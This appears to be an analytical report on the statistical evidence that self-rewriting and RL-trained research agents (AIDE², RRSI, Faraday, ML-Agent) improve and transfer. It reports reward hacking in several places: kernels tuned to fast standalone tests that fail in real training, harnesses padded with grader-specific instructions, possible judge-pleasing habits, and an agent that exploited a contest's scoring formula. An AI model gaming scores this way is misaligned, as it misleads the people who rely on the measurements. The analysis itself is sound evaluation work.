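The paper says that the final agent matches or exceeds the human-built agent on all four benchmarks, but it is clearly better only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, where the human-built agent was already better than the starting agent, the difference between the final and human-built agents is well within the noise. On ALE-Bench and the weather task, the human-built agent was not clearly better than the starting agent, so it was no harder to beat. The evidence that the human-built agent is a strong baseline comes from FML-Bench, where it outscored six other research agents by margins that were small compared with the noise among the leaders. That comparison leaves out the agent that FML-Bench's creators built.

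The step-47 agent scored higher than the final agent on MLE-Bench and the weather task. Srikanth and colleagues say some such variation is expected when the selection benchmark mixes different types of task. But both differences are smaller than one standard error, so they may be due to chance. Only ALE-Bench gives clear evidence that the second half of the run produced a better agent.

### What the error bars average over

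The published error bars seem to show how much the scores vary between repeats, not between tasks. Srikanth and colleagues say so for one chart of FML-Bench results, where they averaged all 18 tasks within each repeat and took the standard error of the three averages. The MLE-Bench errors are too small to reflect variation between contests. If 0.006 were a standard error over 22 contests, the starting agent's scores would have a standard deviation of less than 0.03, so it would have finished at nearly the same percentile in every contest.

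A lead of 3.5 standard errors would normally have a p-value of about 0.05%. With only three averages per agent, the p-value is about 4% on MLE-Bench and 3% on FML-Bench. The ALE-Bench gain is based on ten repeats, and its p-value is below 0.01%.

These p-values concern only the tasks that the agents attempted. For other tasks of the same kind, τ from the earlier variance formula also matters, and we can work backwards to find how large it could be before each gain stopped being significant:

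- On ALE-Bench, the gains on individual problems could have a standard deviation of up to about 340 points, more than the average gain of 254.
- On MLE-Bench, the limit is about 0.08, or 8 percentile points.
- On FML-Bench, the limit is about 8 points, compared with an average gain of 4.9.

The ALE-Bench gain very probably extends to similar contest problems. The MLE-Bench gain may not, since a new search method could easily raise an agent by 25 percentile points in one contest and leave it unchanged in the next. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post about Weco's first report on the system in July, gives a p-value of 0.41% for almost the same gain without naming the test used. If the p-value came from a paired test over the 22 contests, it would support the broader claim.

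### One new field

The weather task shows the most striking gain, and it is the only task outside the task families in the selection benchmark. In every repeat, both rewritten agents found the same kind of changes to the model's numerical methods and reached almost identical scores. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once in three attempts. Their large error bars are consistent with this. The starting agent's figures, for example, would result from one score of about 0.67 and two of about 0.06.

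A t-test gives a p-value of about 12% for the final agent's lead over the starting agent, because three repeats say little about such an erratic agent. That understates the evidence. Two rewritten agents succeeded six times out of six, while the other two succeeded at most twice out of six, and successes at that rate would rarely split so unevenly by chance. (The two rewritten agents share most of their code, so they aren't fully independent.)

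The weather result still comes from one task, where the score seems to depend mainly on whether the agent finds one particular improvement. The rewritten agents search in a way that finds it reliably. Scores on another weather problem might depend on something else, so the result shows only that the gains can carry over to a new field.

### Shorter prompts or better research?

The final agent differs from the starting agent in two main ways, the first of which is its search policy. The starting agent always tries to improve its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it writes can descend from one early draft. The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", using a rule that favors strategies that have worked well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution under a different strategy.

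The second difference is memory. The starting agent puts the code and output of every previous attempt into its prompts, which grow throughout the run. The final agent writes a short summary of those attempts instead. By the end of a run, its prompts are about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench, over 40 times shorter on the weather task, and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Three of the four benchmarks cap the cost of each run at $5 or $15, so shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

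Several results suggest that cheaper steps don't fully explain the gains. FML-Bench limits every agent to 100 steps rather than by spending, and the final agent still gained 4.9 points there. Five of the starting agent's 54 runs on FML-Bench ended early because the prompt had become too long for the model. But even if each of those runs had scored 0 and would otherwise have scored 20, they would account for less than 2 points of the gain.

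The human-built agent uses prompts 3 to 14 times shorter than the starting agent's, but it did no better on ALE-Bench. Giving the final agent a budget of $20 instead of $5, along with a longer time limit, raised its ALE-Bench score by only 68 points, to 1,858.

Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components drive the agent's performance and which are leftovers. For example, one accepted mechanism was meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but it never changed the choice when they replayed it on the held-out runs. A direct test would add the new memory and the new search policy to the starting agent separately.

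Whether better memory counts as research skill depends on the definition. Srikanth and colleagues are interested in research efficiency, meaning the results an agent gets from a fixed budget, and by that standard a gain from shorter prompts counts as much as a gain from better ideas. A forecaster who wants to know whether agents are getting better at deciding what to try needs to separate the two. Gains from shorter prompts should shrink as budgets grow or models become cheaper, while gains from better choices should last.

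Tests with other models give mixed evidence of transfer. Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting and final agents with three models and a $20 budget. On ALE-Bench, the final agent did better with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 1,858, while the starting agent scored 1,796 with the much more expensive Fable 5. However, 48 of the starting agent's ALE-Bench runs hit the prompt limit, which adds to the gap between the agents. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and with Fable 5, the strongest model on that benchmark, the two agents' scores were within one standard error.

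### Faster searches with similar results

An agent can also improve its harness by keeping what it wrote on earlier tasks. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether this helps with later research tasks. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation, files and code between problems, and in the other it started afresh each time.

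They scored the final solution from 0 to 100, and also calculated a search score, which averages the quality of the best solution found so far over the whole time limit. An agent can raise its search score by finding the same solution sooner. Each row covers 32 tasks:

| Agent | Gain in search score from keeping its work | Gain in final score: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 (+2.0) |
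| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 (+1.3) |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 (+0.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 (−0.2) |

All five agents searched faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions, and its median gain suggests that a few tasks produced most of the improvement. The average advantage of keeping earlier work across agents was 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and 1.2 points at the end. Most of this advantage came from an earlier or better first working solution. When Qin and colleagues removed both effects from the comparison, every agent did slightly worse with its earlier work than without it.

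For most agents, the paper compares only one pair of runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol it makes three comparisons, in which the gain in search score varied by up to 7.1 points and the gain in final score by up to 0.75. The paper calls this variation small, which is true relative to the search gains of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 but not those of the other three agents. Four of the five final gains are too close to zero to interpret.

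In another experiment, the agents could keep only written notes about their earlier findings. For two of the agents, notes from unrelated problems raised final scores about as much as relevant notes did. An agent can therefore benefit from notes for reasons that have little to do with what it learned.

The size of AIDE²'s gains may depend heavily on the budget at which researchers measure them. Testing each agent at several budgets would show whether the starting agent catches up as the budget grows.

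### Does the process work more than once?

Srikanth and colleagues completed three runs of the whole process but report held-out scores for agents from only one, so those scores are weak evidence about the method. The grades from the other two runs can't replace the missing scores, because the best grade can never fall.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, which would be necessary for gains to compound. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in charge for another three. In all six runs, the agent in charge began by rewriting the step-47 agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. With the step-47 agent in charge, grades reached their final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and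 colleagues call the results inconclusive.

With three runs on each side, a t-test reliably detects a difference only if it is about three times the standard deviation between runs, so the comparison was unlikely to find a significant one. The comparison also used grades from the selection benchmark, so even an agent that clearly scored higher might have been better only at raising those grades. *RSI-Env* (2026), which lets agents retrain models as well as edit harnesses, likewise found that stronger outside improvers did not consistently produce better results.

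A second run is sometimes feasible. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated every main run of their harness-rewriting method and tested both resulting agents on the same benchmarks. On the five benchmarks that were not used in the rewriting, every gain appeared again, and the two runs' scores never differed by more than 0.6 points.

The two scores on APEX-Agents differed by 0.3 points, which is less than the noise would lead one to expect. Each agent attempts each of the benchmark's 480 office tasks once. If single attempts have a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the earlier examples, the difference between two runs of the same agent would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Luck probably made the runs look more alike than they were, but the repetition still makes it unlikely that the method's gains came from one lucky run.

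### Cheating on kernels

An agent that rewrites itself to get higher scores might learn to cheat, so Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving its purpose. The agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a model's calculations on a graphics processor, and saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into real training programs for three kinds of model, which gave 38 kernel-program pairs. They counted a pair as hacked if the kernel was at least 2% faster by itself but crashed or lost more than half of that advantage in real training.

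The rate was 55% (21 of 38 pairs) for the starting agent, 39% (15) for the step-47 agent, 32% (12) for the final agent and 39% (15) for the human-built agent. The final agent leads the human-built agent by three pairs. Even if the two agents differed on only those three, the p-value would be 25%.

The fall from 21 to 12 is stronger evidence, though its significance depends on how many pairs changed in each direction. If nine pairs went from hacked to honest and none went the other way, the p-value is 0.4%. If 14 improved and five got worse, it is 6%. The pairs also share kernels and training programs, so they provide less evidence than 38 independent tests would. An agent can also lower its rate by failing to speed up kernels, because a kernel with no advantage in the first test can't lose it in the second.

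The figures have also changed since July. According to Noqta, Weco's first report gave 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for the human-built one. If that report also covered 38 pairs, the starting agent's count fell from 24 to 21 between the two reports. That drop of three is as large as the final agent's lead over the human-built agent.

### When a better score doesn't carry over

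AIDE²'s gains on new benchmarks are not typical of harness rewriting. Xia and colleagues started from one harness and improved it with five methods, including their own. Each method used 120 legal tasks from a benchmark called Harvey LAB as its selection benchmark. The researchers tested the resulting harnesses on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and three different benchmarks of professional work. They also tried their own method without its safeguards.

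| Method | 120 selection tasks | 40 other tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| RRSI without safeguards | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method improved by a similar amount on the 40 held-out tasks from the same benchmark, but only RRSI, the method of Xia and colleagues, clearly improved on the other benchmarks. The other methods scored within 1.7 points of the starting harness there, a difference that could be noise. A test on only unseen tasks from the same source would not have shown this difference between RRSI and the rest. That is a reason to give less weight to AIDE²'s results on familiar families of task, although those tasks did come from separate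 benchmarks.

The changes to the harnesses show what went wrong. Meta-Harness added 730 words of instructions that restate how Harvey LAB grades its tasks. TTHE added about 8,500 words, including about 1,000 that apply only to documents with tracked changes. Neither addition named a particular task. RRSI accepted only four edits, all of which make the agent check its work before it finishes, for example by looking for figures from the source documents that are missing from its report.

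RRSI gets this result by limiting which rewrites it accepts. Early rewrites may combine three or four changes, but later ones may contain only one. Before any scoring, a language model rejects rewrites that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the selection benchmark. Xia and colleagues also measured how much the score of an unchanged harness varies, and a rewrite can't score below the best so far by more than that amount. A rewrite that uses more computing has to improve the score enough to justify it. Removing these safeguards raised the selection score from 90.5 to 92.8 but eliminated most of the gain elsewhere.

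The summary of *RRSI* reports gains of up to 14.1 points on the selection benchmark and up to 4.7 points on others, but these two figures come from different experiments. The 14.1-point gain was on Terminal-Bench, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the resulting harness gained 2.2 points on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. The 4.7-point gain was on JobBench, one of the three professional benchmarks, after a gain of only 1.1 points on the selection tasks. The selection gain therefore poorly predicted the gain on other benchmarks.

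Xia and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling tasks, and all five intervals for benchmarks outside the selection process exclude zero. The interval is 2.9 to 7.4 points for JobBench and 1.1 to 12.1 for Frontier-Eng, a set of engineering problems. But none of these benchmarks tests machine-learning research. The RRSI agent also processed about 55% more text per attempt than the starting agent on the Harvey LAB selection tasks, whereas AIDE² gave all its agents the same budget.

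### Learning from failures

Srikanth and colleagues tested two rewritten agents on held-out tasks. Testing more of the rewritten agents would show whether the gains build up steadily or come and go. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, for agents that learn by updating a memory, a set of written skills or a harness. The tasks included household chores in a simulated home, online shopping and customer service, but no research. The agents worked through tasks they had already failed three times, never saw a score, and could learn only from further failures.

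At each checkpoint, Zhao and colleagues froze the agent and tested it on the same held-out tasks. Across ten models, performance on these tasks rose little and sometimes fell, even after 800 practice tasks. When the agents used their new notes to retry tasks they had just failed, they solved some of them. Part of that is luck, because an agent with a one-in-five chance of solving a task will fail four attempts in a row 41% of the time, and can then succeed on the next attempt without having improved.

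Bad lessons were one cause. On the household tasks, between 31% and 47% of the updates that Zhao and colleagues reviewed gave the wrong cause for a failure. But even the correct lessons were too specific to the tasks that had produced them. When the researchers kept only the lessons that people had checked, the agents solved more of those tasks, but in four of five cases they did no better on the held-out tasks than agents with no lessons.

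Agents improved considerably more on held-out tasks when they could learn from tasks they had completed, while telling them how their failures had been scored helped only a little. The outer agent in AIDE² sees the grades of every earlier agent and builds on the best one, so the poor results with failures alone are not a strong reason to doubt its gains. Those results do show that an agent can keep getting better at the tasks it has practised while its held-out performance stays the same, and the grades from AIDE²'s two untested runs cannot rule that out.

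## Do the gains of agents trained by reinforcement learning transfer?

Falck and colleagues trained an agent, Faraday, to reproduce figures from machine-learning papers, and it also got better at reproducing figures from scientific papers it had never practised on. Its lead over commercial agents is less certain, because the same judge graded both its training and the test. Falck and colleagues report only one successful training run, so nobody knows how often their method would work. Other groups' agents have also improved on new tasks, but the size of the improvement varies greatly from task to task.

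### How Faraday works

Faraday is a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, that directs the much larger model behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It reads the paper, plans the experiments and checks the results, and is instructed to leave all programming to Codex. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of a processor, so it often has to design a smaller version of the original experiment.

Each attempt gets its score in three steps:

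1. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the paper without the missing figure and writes a grading guide for the task.
2. Codex, running GPT-5.5, spends up to ten minutes examining the agent's code, the record of its work and the original figure.
3. Codex gives marks from 0 to 1 for visual match, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to its method, effort and integrity. The average is the score.

During training, Faraday made eight attempts each time it practised a task. In the test, it made eight attempts at each of 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to the sciences. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did the same tasks in their developers' coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

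### Practised tasks and new tasks

Faraday outscored Claude and Codex on 73% of the tasks that Falck and colleagues call in-distribution and on 60% of those they call out-of-distribution. The in-distribution tasks are the 242 tasks Faraday was trained on. Each training step used ten of them, so by step 659 Faraday had gone through the whole set about 27 times. Therefore, only the 60% figure measures performance on new tasks.

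The main test has no unseen machine-learning papers, so it can't show how much of the drop from 73% to 60% comes from unfamiliar papers and how much from unfamiliar subjects.

How strong the 60% result is depends on what counts as a win. Falck and colleagues write that Faraday beat "both Claude and Codex" on 73% of training tasks, and "Claude and Codex" on 60% of test tasks. The parallel wording suggests that a win means beating both rivals on the same task. If all three agents were equally good, Faraday would beat both on a third of tasks. If the 60% instead describes its record against each rival separately, Faraday would win half the time by chance.

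Sixty percent of 68 tasks is 41 wins. That is 4.7 standard deviations above the 23 wins expected at a chance rate of one third, but only 1.7 above the 34 expected at a rate of one half, which gives a p-value of about 11%.

Even if a win means beating both Claude and Codex, a chance rate of one third is slightly too low for testing whether Faraday is better than Claude. If Codex were so weak that it never came first, an agent as good as Claude would win half the time. But Faraday's average test score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's, so Claude and Codex were close, and the right chance rate is probably not much above a third. Even if it were 40%, the 41 wins would be 3.4 standard deviations above the expected number.

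The evidence is somewhat weaker because some tasks come from the same paper. The full set has 310 tasks from 100 papers, with as many as 13 from one paper. If the test tasks also average about three per paper, they come from roughly 22 papers. If results within a paper have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 2, and the result falls from 4.7 standard deviations to 3.3. Papers with many tasks would lower that figure further, but luck in the choice of tasks would still be an unlikely explanation for the wins.

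The size of the lead is less clear. With the values of τ and σ from the earlier examples, the standard error of the average difference between two agents would be 2.6 points, or 3.2 after allowing for shared papers. If Claude averaged 60 points, a 6% lead would be 3.6 points. Averages of five marks probably vary less than in those examples, but the lead could still easily be half or twice its measured size.

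### The gain over the starting model

Comparing Faraday with the untrained Qwen model, in the same harness and with the same coding tool, would show whether the gains from training transfer. Comparing it with Claude would not. Faraday could lead Claude because its starting model was already good at these tasks, or trail Claude even after improving a great deal.

Comparing Faraday with the untrained model gives stronger evidence of transfer. The untrained model was the weakest agent that Falck and colleagues tested, and Faraday was the strongest. Unless the order was different on the science papers, Faraday's gain over the untrained model there must be larger than its 8% lead over Codex. Falck and colleagues describe the improvement as comprehensive, on test tasks as well as training tasks.

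Before training, Qwen with Codex as a tool did worse than Codex alone, so some of the gain may come from learning to delegate. Some may also come from effort, since Faraday's advantage over its rivals on the training tasks was largest in experimental effort, support for the claim and visual match. Faraday only roughly matched Claude on integrity and faithfulness to the paper's method, which counts against the claim that it is a more rigorous scientist.

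Codex also often stopped early. Falck and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to improve Codex's prompt, based on Codex's attempts and the judge's feedback. The final prompt includes a note that agents submitted with more than 40 of their 60 minutes unused, and an instruction to keep working. The new prompt barely raised Codex's scores, but it also describes this instruction as the most ignored one, so the experiment doesn't show how Codex would do if it used the full hour.

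Persistence is useful in research, but a developer has cheaper ways to get it than training a new model. Comparing scores after 15, 30 and 60 minutes would show how much of Faraday's lead comes from working longer.

### One training run in five stages

Falck and colleagues describe a single training run, whose setup they changed along the way. Faraday began with a weaker coding tool and a 30-minute limit. At step 101, they changed the numerical precision and doubled the learning rate. At step 383, they switched to GPT-5.5 as the coding tool and extended the limit to an hour. From step 491, the judge graded every attempt three times and estimated which of the agent's actions deserved credit. Before the last 24 steps, they corrected the captions of 17% of the tasks.

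They report no second run of this sequence, so the 544 test attempts all come from one trained agent. They don't say why training stopped at step 659 or whether test scores influenced the decision. They did run at least one earlier checkpoint on the test tasks, to see whether a better coding tool would help it. If they had chosen the best of five equally good checkpoints by test score, noise between repeats alone would have raised the reported score by about 1.5 points. That would matter for the lead over Claude but much less for the gain over the starting model.

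The method can also fail. When Falck and colleagues continued training from a late checkpoint without assigning credit to individual actions, the agent's performance collapsed after about 50 steps. They describe one warning sign as common before such collapses, which suggests that they saw several. They may therefore have needed several attempts to produce the published agent, and a laboratory copying the method would want to know how many.

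Falck and colleagues also trained a model without the coding tool. It collapsed after about 300 steps, and they conclude that the tool is important for the best performance. But this model was trained from scratch with the settings of Faraday's final stage, so it also missed Faraday's gradual build-up. With one run of each version, we can't tell whether the collapse came from the missing tool or the missing build-up.

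### The same judge in training and testing

Chen and colleagues showed that a test judge overstates a held-out gain when it shares the training judge's bias. Faraday had the same judge in training and testing, so the whole bias carries over to the test. If Faraday learned habits that raise its scores by 3 points without improving its work, its measured gain is 3 points too high. Testing on new papers doesn't prevent this, because the judge can reward the same habits on a chemistry paper as on a machine-learning paper.

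Falck and colleagues hid the grading guides from Faraday, which made it harder to target particular items. The attempt to improve Codex's prompt is also some evidence against a large bias, because the prompt's author saw the judge's feedback and still couldn't raise Codex's scores much. But that attempt used only 1,920 tries, compared with about 53,000 in Faraday's training. Training can also instill habits that are hard to put into instructions.

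GPT-5.5 is the judge, Faraday's programmer and, in Codex, one of Faraday's rivals. If its scoring favors its own style of code, that would help both Faraday and Codex against Claude but would not explain Faraday's lead over Codex.

### What the human experts ranked

To check the judge, Falck and colleagues paid researchers with completed or ongoing PhDs to rank attempts without knowing which agent had made them. In one study, 19 researchers produced 76 rankings of six attempts each. The rankings covered ten tasks where the judge disagreed most with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task.

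The agreement figures are rank correlations, converted here to the chance that two gradings put a pair of attempts in the same order. Two gradings by Faraday's judge agreed about 83% of the time, two humans about 65%, and the judge and a human about 60%. The simpler judge agreed with humans about 58% of the time. Where the two judges clearly disagreed, humans sided with Faraday's judge in 63% of cases (p = 0.11). The cases were chosen to be difficult, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks. Still, Faraday's judge agrees with itself much more often than with humans, and all ten tasks came from the training set.

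In a second study, 11 researchers ranked attempts by Faraday, Claude and Codex, and put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, compared with about 14 expected by chance. However, they saw only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 20 points above both rivals. The study shows that humans usually agree with the judge when it strongly favours Faraday, but Falck and colleagues say it can't show whether humans prefer Faraday on average. Selecting cases with large leads also tends to select cases where the judge's errors favoured Faraday.

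The study included no cases where the judge strongly favoured Claude or Codex, so it is unclear whether humans would have agreed with the judge just as often in such cases or still preferred Faraday.

A better test would have experts compare Faraday and Claude on randomly chosen attempts at the science tasks. If experts truly preferred Faraday 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would detect that preference with 80% power. This would cost around £30,000 at the £150 per ranking that Falck and colleagues paid. A cheaper check would regrade the existing attempts with a different company's model and independently written grading guides.

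### Longer tasks and altered papers

Falck and colleagues also tested whether Faraday could make use of more time and computing power. They ran Faraday and Claude once each on eight figures that an agent could reproduce at full scale with up to eight hours and eight large processors. Faraday had the higher average and won on five of the eight. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would win on at least five 36% of the time. In a two-sided test that counts wins, only a win on all eight would have been significant at the 5% level.

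The paper says in its appendix that Faraday "generalises to longer time horizons and larger compute resources", but the result is compatible with no advantage. The main text says more cautiously that a stronger claim would need more tasks and a judge that has been checked on work at this scale.

In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two altered versions of each of ten papers, five of them from the training set. One version made the original claim about different data, and the other made a different claim, usually the reverse. Faraday beat Codex on 19 of the 20 resulting tasks. Chance can't explain that, even if the two versions of each paper count as one observation.

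But the reversed claims are often false. One altered paper asserts that a correction step in a standard training algorithm makes no difference, though the original showed that it does. A careful researcher should fail to reproduce that claim and say so. The grading guides can reward an honest report of a mismatch, but nobody checked the judge against human opinion on these tasks. The 19 wins may therefore reflect good research or an ability to produce the expected figure.

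### Nine practice tasks

*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller agent on far fewer tasks. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate 10,000 recorded attempts by another agent at nine machine-learning tasks. It then practised single actions through reinforcement learning, because a complete attempt can take hours. Each action started from a point partway through a recorded attempt, and the reward depended on whether the action improved the result.

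They tested the agent eight times on each of ten other Kaggle contests. The score is the percentage improvement over a simple starting program. The table compares ML-Agent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model that can follow instructions, in the harness that ML-Agent's training used:

| Held-out task | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ML-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing individual whales | 12.25 | 72.89 |
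| Cleaning up scanned documents | 2.10 | 52.38 |
| Identifying plants from leaves | 2.52 | 13.87 |
| Matching phrases in patents | 3.75 | 12.96 |
| Telling icebergs from ships | −6.32 | 1.41 |
| Average of the other five | 0.25 | 1.12 |

ML-Agent did better on all ten tasks, including the five in the last row. If the two agents were equally good, one or the other would win all ten only 0.2% of the time. ML-Agent's training therefore very probably helps on other contests of this kind.

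The average gain of 14.4 points is much less certain, because two tasks, on whales and scanned documents, account for 77% of it. Treating the ten tasks as a sample gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 30 points, and the median gain is only 5 points. To show wider generalization, Liu and colleagues added five more tasks, including ones on medical images, sound recordings and share prices. ML-Agent again beat the Qwen model on all five, but by an average of only 3.4 points.

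How the score is calculated contributes to these differences. An agent can improve a poor starting program by 70%, but it can barely improve one that is already nearly perfect. Averaging percentages therefore gives the most weight to contests with weak starting programs.

The evidence that ML-Agent improved is much stronger than the evidence for how it ranks against other agents. *ML-Agent* claims in its abstract that its agent performs comparably to agents using much larger models such as GPT-5. Over the ten held-out tasks and three training tasks, ML-Agent averaged 16.4, compared with 18.1 to 21.0 for GPT-5 in three harnesses and 6.8 to 13.1 for DeepSeek-R1. But it beat DeepSeek-R1 in its best harness on only six of the ten held-out tasks.

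#### When practice made new tasks worse

Imitation alone produced almost no gain on the held-out tasks. After reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks, the average held-out score rose to about 3%, 6% and 16%, respectively. Training on a wider range of tasks may therefore help transfer, though each figure appears to come from one trained model.

Other versions of the training improved scores on the practised tasks but helped little or not at all on new ones. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores were about 13% above the starting programs on three practised tasks and 12% below them on the held-out tasks. With a simpler reward, the figures were +9.8% and −1.7%. When the agent practised whole attempts instead of single actions, they were +10.7% and +2.9%.

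A bad result on one task can dominate these averages. On the leaf contest, for example, one GPT-5 agent's average was 46% worse than the starting program, with a standard deviation of 117 points. Training each version a second time would show whether its failure to transfer was typical. Even so, a developer who looked only at the tasks the agents had practised would have seen clear progress in all three cases.

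Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs and state no rule for choosing a checkpoint. The reinforcement-learning stage was one pass through the data, or 39 updates, which leaves less room for selection than Faraday's changing schedule. But they plotted held-out scores every five updates, so they could have adjusted the training in response.

### What happened when researchers trained again

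The clearest information about repeated training comes from a study that didn't use reinforcement learning. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 invent machine-learning tasks based on real datasets. The 1,000 topics yielded 555 tasks that ran properly. GPT-5 attempted them repeatedly, and smaller Qwen models learned to imitate 17,000 of its better attempts.

They tested the models three times on each of the 13 tasks in MLGym, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The overall score, AUP, rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion model and 5.9% for the 14-billion model. With three evaluations of each version, the p-values are roughly 5%, 15% and 10%. All three models improved, which strengthens the evidence, but they were tested on the same 13 tasks, so the results are not fully independent.

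Cai and colleagues then trained the two larger models with three different seeds and evaluated each agent three times. The average gain fell from 9.1% to 4.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.9% to 4.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Training still helped on average, but the original 8-billion-parameter agent's gain was about twice the average from the repeated runs. In the paper's checklist, which apparently comes from an earlier draft, they wrote that repeating full training runs was not feasible.

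A later version of the largest model, which also learned from GPT-5.4's attempts, reportedly gained 7.0%. This figure uses the best run from one evaluation seed. The original version gained 1.8% by the same measure but 5.9% over three seeds, so the measure is too noisy to show that the extra data helped. Cai and colleagues nevertheless adopted the later version as their main 14-billion-parameter model because of this result.

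#### More valid answers

Most of the improvement seems to come from producing a valid result more often. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model produced one in 21 of its 39 MLGym runs, and the trained model did so in 38. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the number rose from 29 to 38 after training. On the eight tasks where the untrained 14-billion-parameter model always produced a valid result, the trained model scored higher on five and lower on three.

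This is a real gain in the ability to implement research, and more useful in practice than a slightly better idea, but it provides little evidence of better research taste. Cai and colleagues found that untrained agents often got stuck repeating ineffective edits, while trained agents escaped these loops. They acknowledge that imitation teaches an agent to carry out and refine experiments, not to explore or produce novel ideas.

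Memorization of the test tasks is unlikely to explain the gains on MLGym. No run of eight words appeared in both the invented tasks and the test tasks, and only six of the 555 invented tasks were even moderately similar in meaning to an MLGym task. However, Cai and colleagues built all the invented tasks in MLGym's format. On five tasks from MLAgentBench, which has different code and graders, the 14-billion-parameter model's average rose from 0.13 to 0.42 on a normalized scale. With only three evaluations of each version of the model, the p-value for that increase is about 0.1, so familiarity with the format could still explain part of the larger MLGym result.

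### Getting better at the same task

Reinforcement learning can produce large, repeatable gains that are not evidence of transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model for each of 12 Kaggle contests and tested each copy on the contest it was trained on. They repeated the training three times per contest, usually with almost identical results, and every trained model beat the untrained one in the AIDE harness. In the leaf contest, for example, the error measure fell from 0.88 to 0.12.

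Yang and colleagues used the benchmark's own grader both to reward the agent during training and to produce the final result, so the agent practised on the test score. The "held-out data" in their paper are the rows of each contest's dataset that the submitted program has to predict, so the term does not indicate a test of transfer.

They also report the best of 128 solutions, chosen by that final score, whereas the rival agents had to choose a solution without seeing that score. Toledo and colleagues measured this advantage on similar contests. It inflates the headline result, an average lead of 22% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

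Yang and colleagues ask how best to use computing power on a single problem, so it makes sense to train on that problem. They don't claim that the trained models would do better at anything else. Some of what the models learned would clearly not transfer. In an early experiment on finding the emotional part of a tweet, the agent stopped using machine learning and wrote a program that searched for a phrase using the contest's scoring formula.

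The four studies differ most in what they repeated. Faraday has by far the most held-out tasks, but only the imitation study trained its agents again and tested them on new tasks:

| Agent | Training runs | Held-out tasks | Repeats per task | Fields in the held-out test | How the researchers chose the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faraday | 1 reported, in five stages | 68, plus 8 at full scale | 8 (1 at full scale) | AI applied to the sciences; three full-scale tasks on machine learning | No rule given; training ended at step 659 |
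| ML-Agent | 1 reported | 10, plus 5 added | 8 | Machine-learning contests with images, text, tables, sound and time series | No rule given; training lasted one pass |
| ML-AutoResearch (imitation) | 1 per model size; 3 for the two larger sizes in a follow-up | 13 in MLGym, 5 in MLAgentBench, 1 other | 3 on MLGym and MLAgentBench | Machine learning, including games and reinforcement learning | Training had a maximum number of steps; an MLGym score decided the later 14-billion version |
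| One model per Kaggle contest | 3 per contest | None | Best of 128 solutions to the practised contest | None | After the reward stopped improving |

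## How should a limited evaluation budget be spent?

A team that wants to show that its training method works should first pay for a second training run. After a few training runs, it should usually add new tasks before more repeats. Testing five trained agents on 20 tasks, repeating each task three times at $5 per attempt, costs $3,000 with a well-measured baseline and can reliably detect a gain of about 12 points. An ordinary significance test is not suitable for a developer who wants to show that a dangerous skill has not spread.

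### A plan with prices

Suppose the invented team trains five agents from A0 with different seeds. It tests each agent three times on each of 20 held-out tasks, four from each of five fields. Each attempt costs $5, the cap that Srikanth and colleagues used on one of their benchmarks, so the 300 attempts cost $1,500.

The team also has to test A0 on the same tasks, with the same limits and equally careful instructions. Three repeats per task would cost $300, but an error in A0's scores shifts all five gains together, so averaging over the agents doesn't remove it. The team should therefore run A0 15 times on each task, as many as the five trained agents combined. The whole evaluation then costs $3,000.

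With R training runs, n tasks, and M attempts at each task by the trained agents together and by A0, the noise model from earlier sections becomes:

**variance of the average gain = η²/R + (τ² + 2σ²/M) / n**

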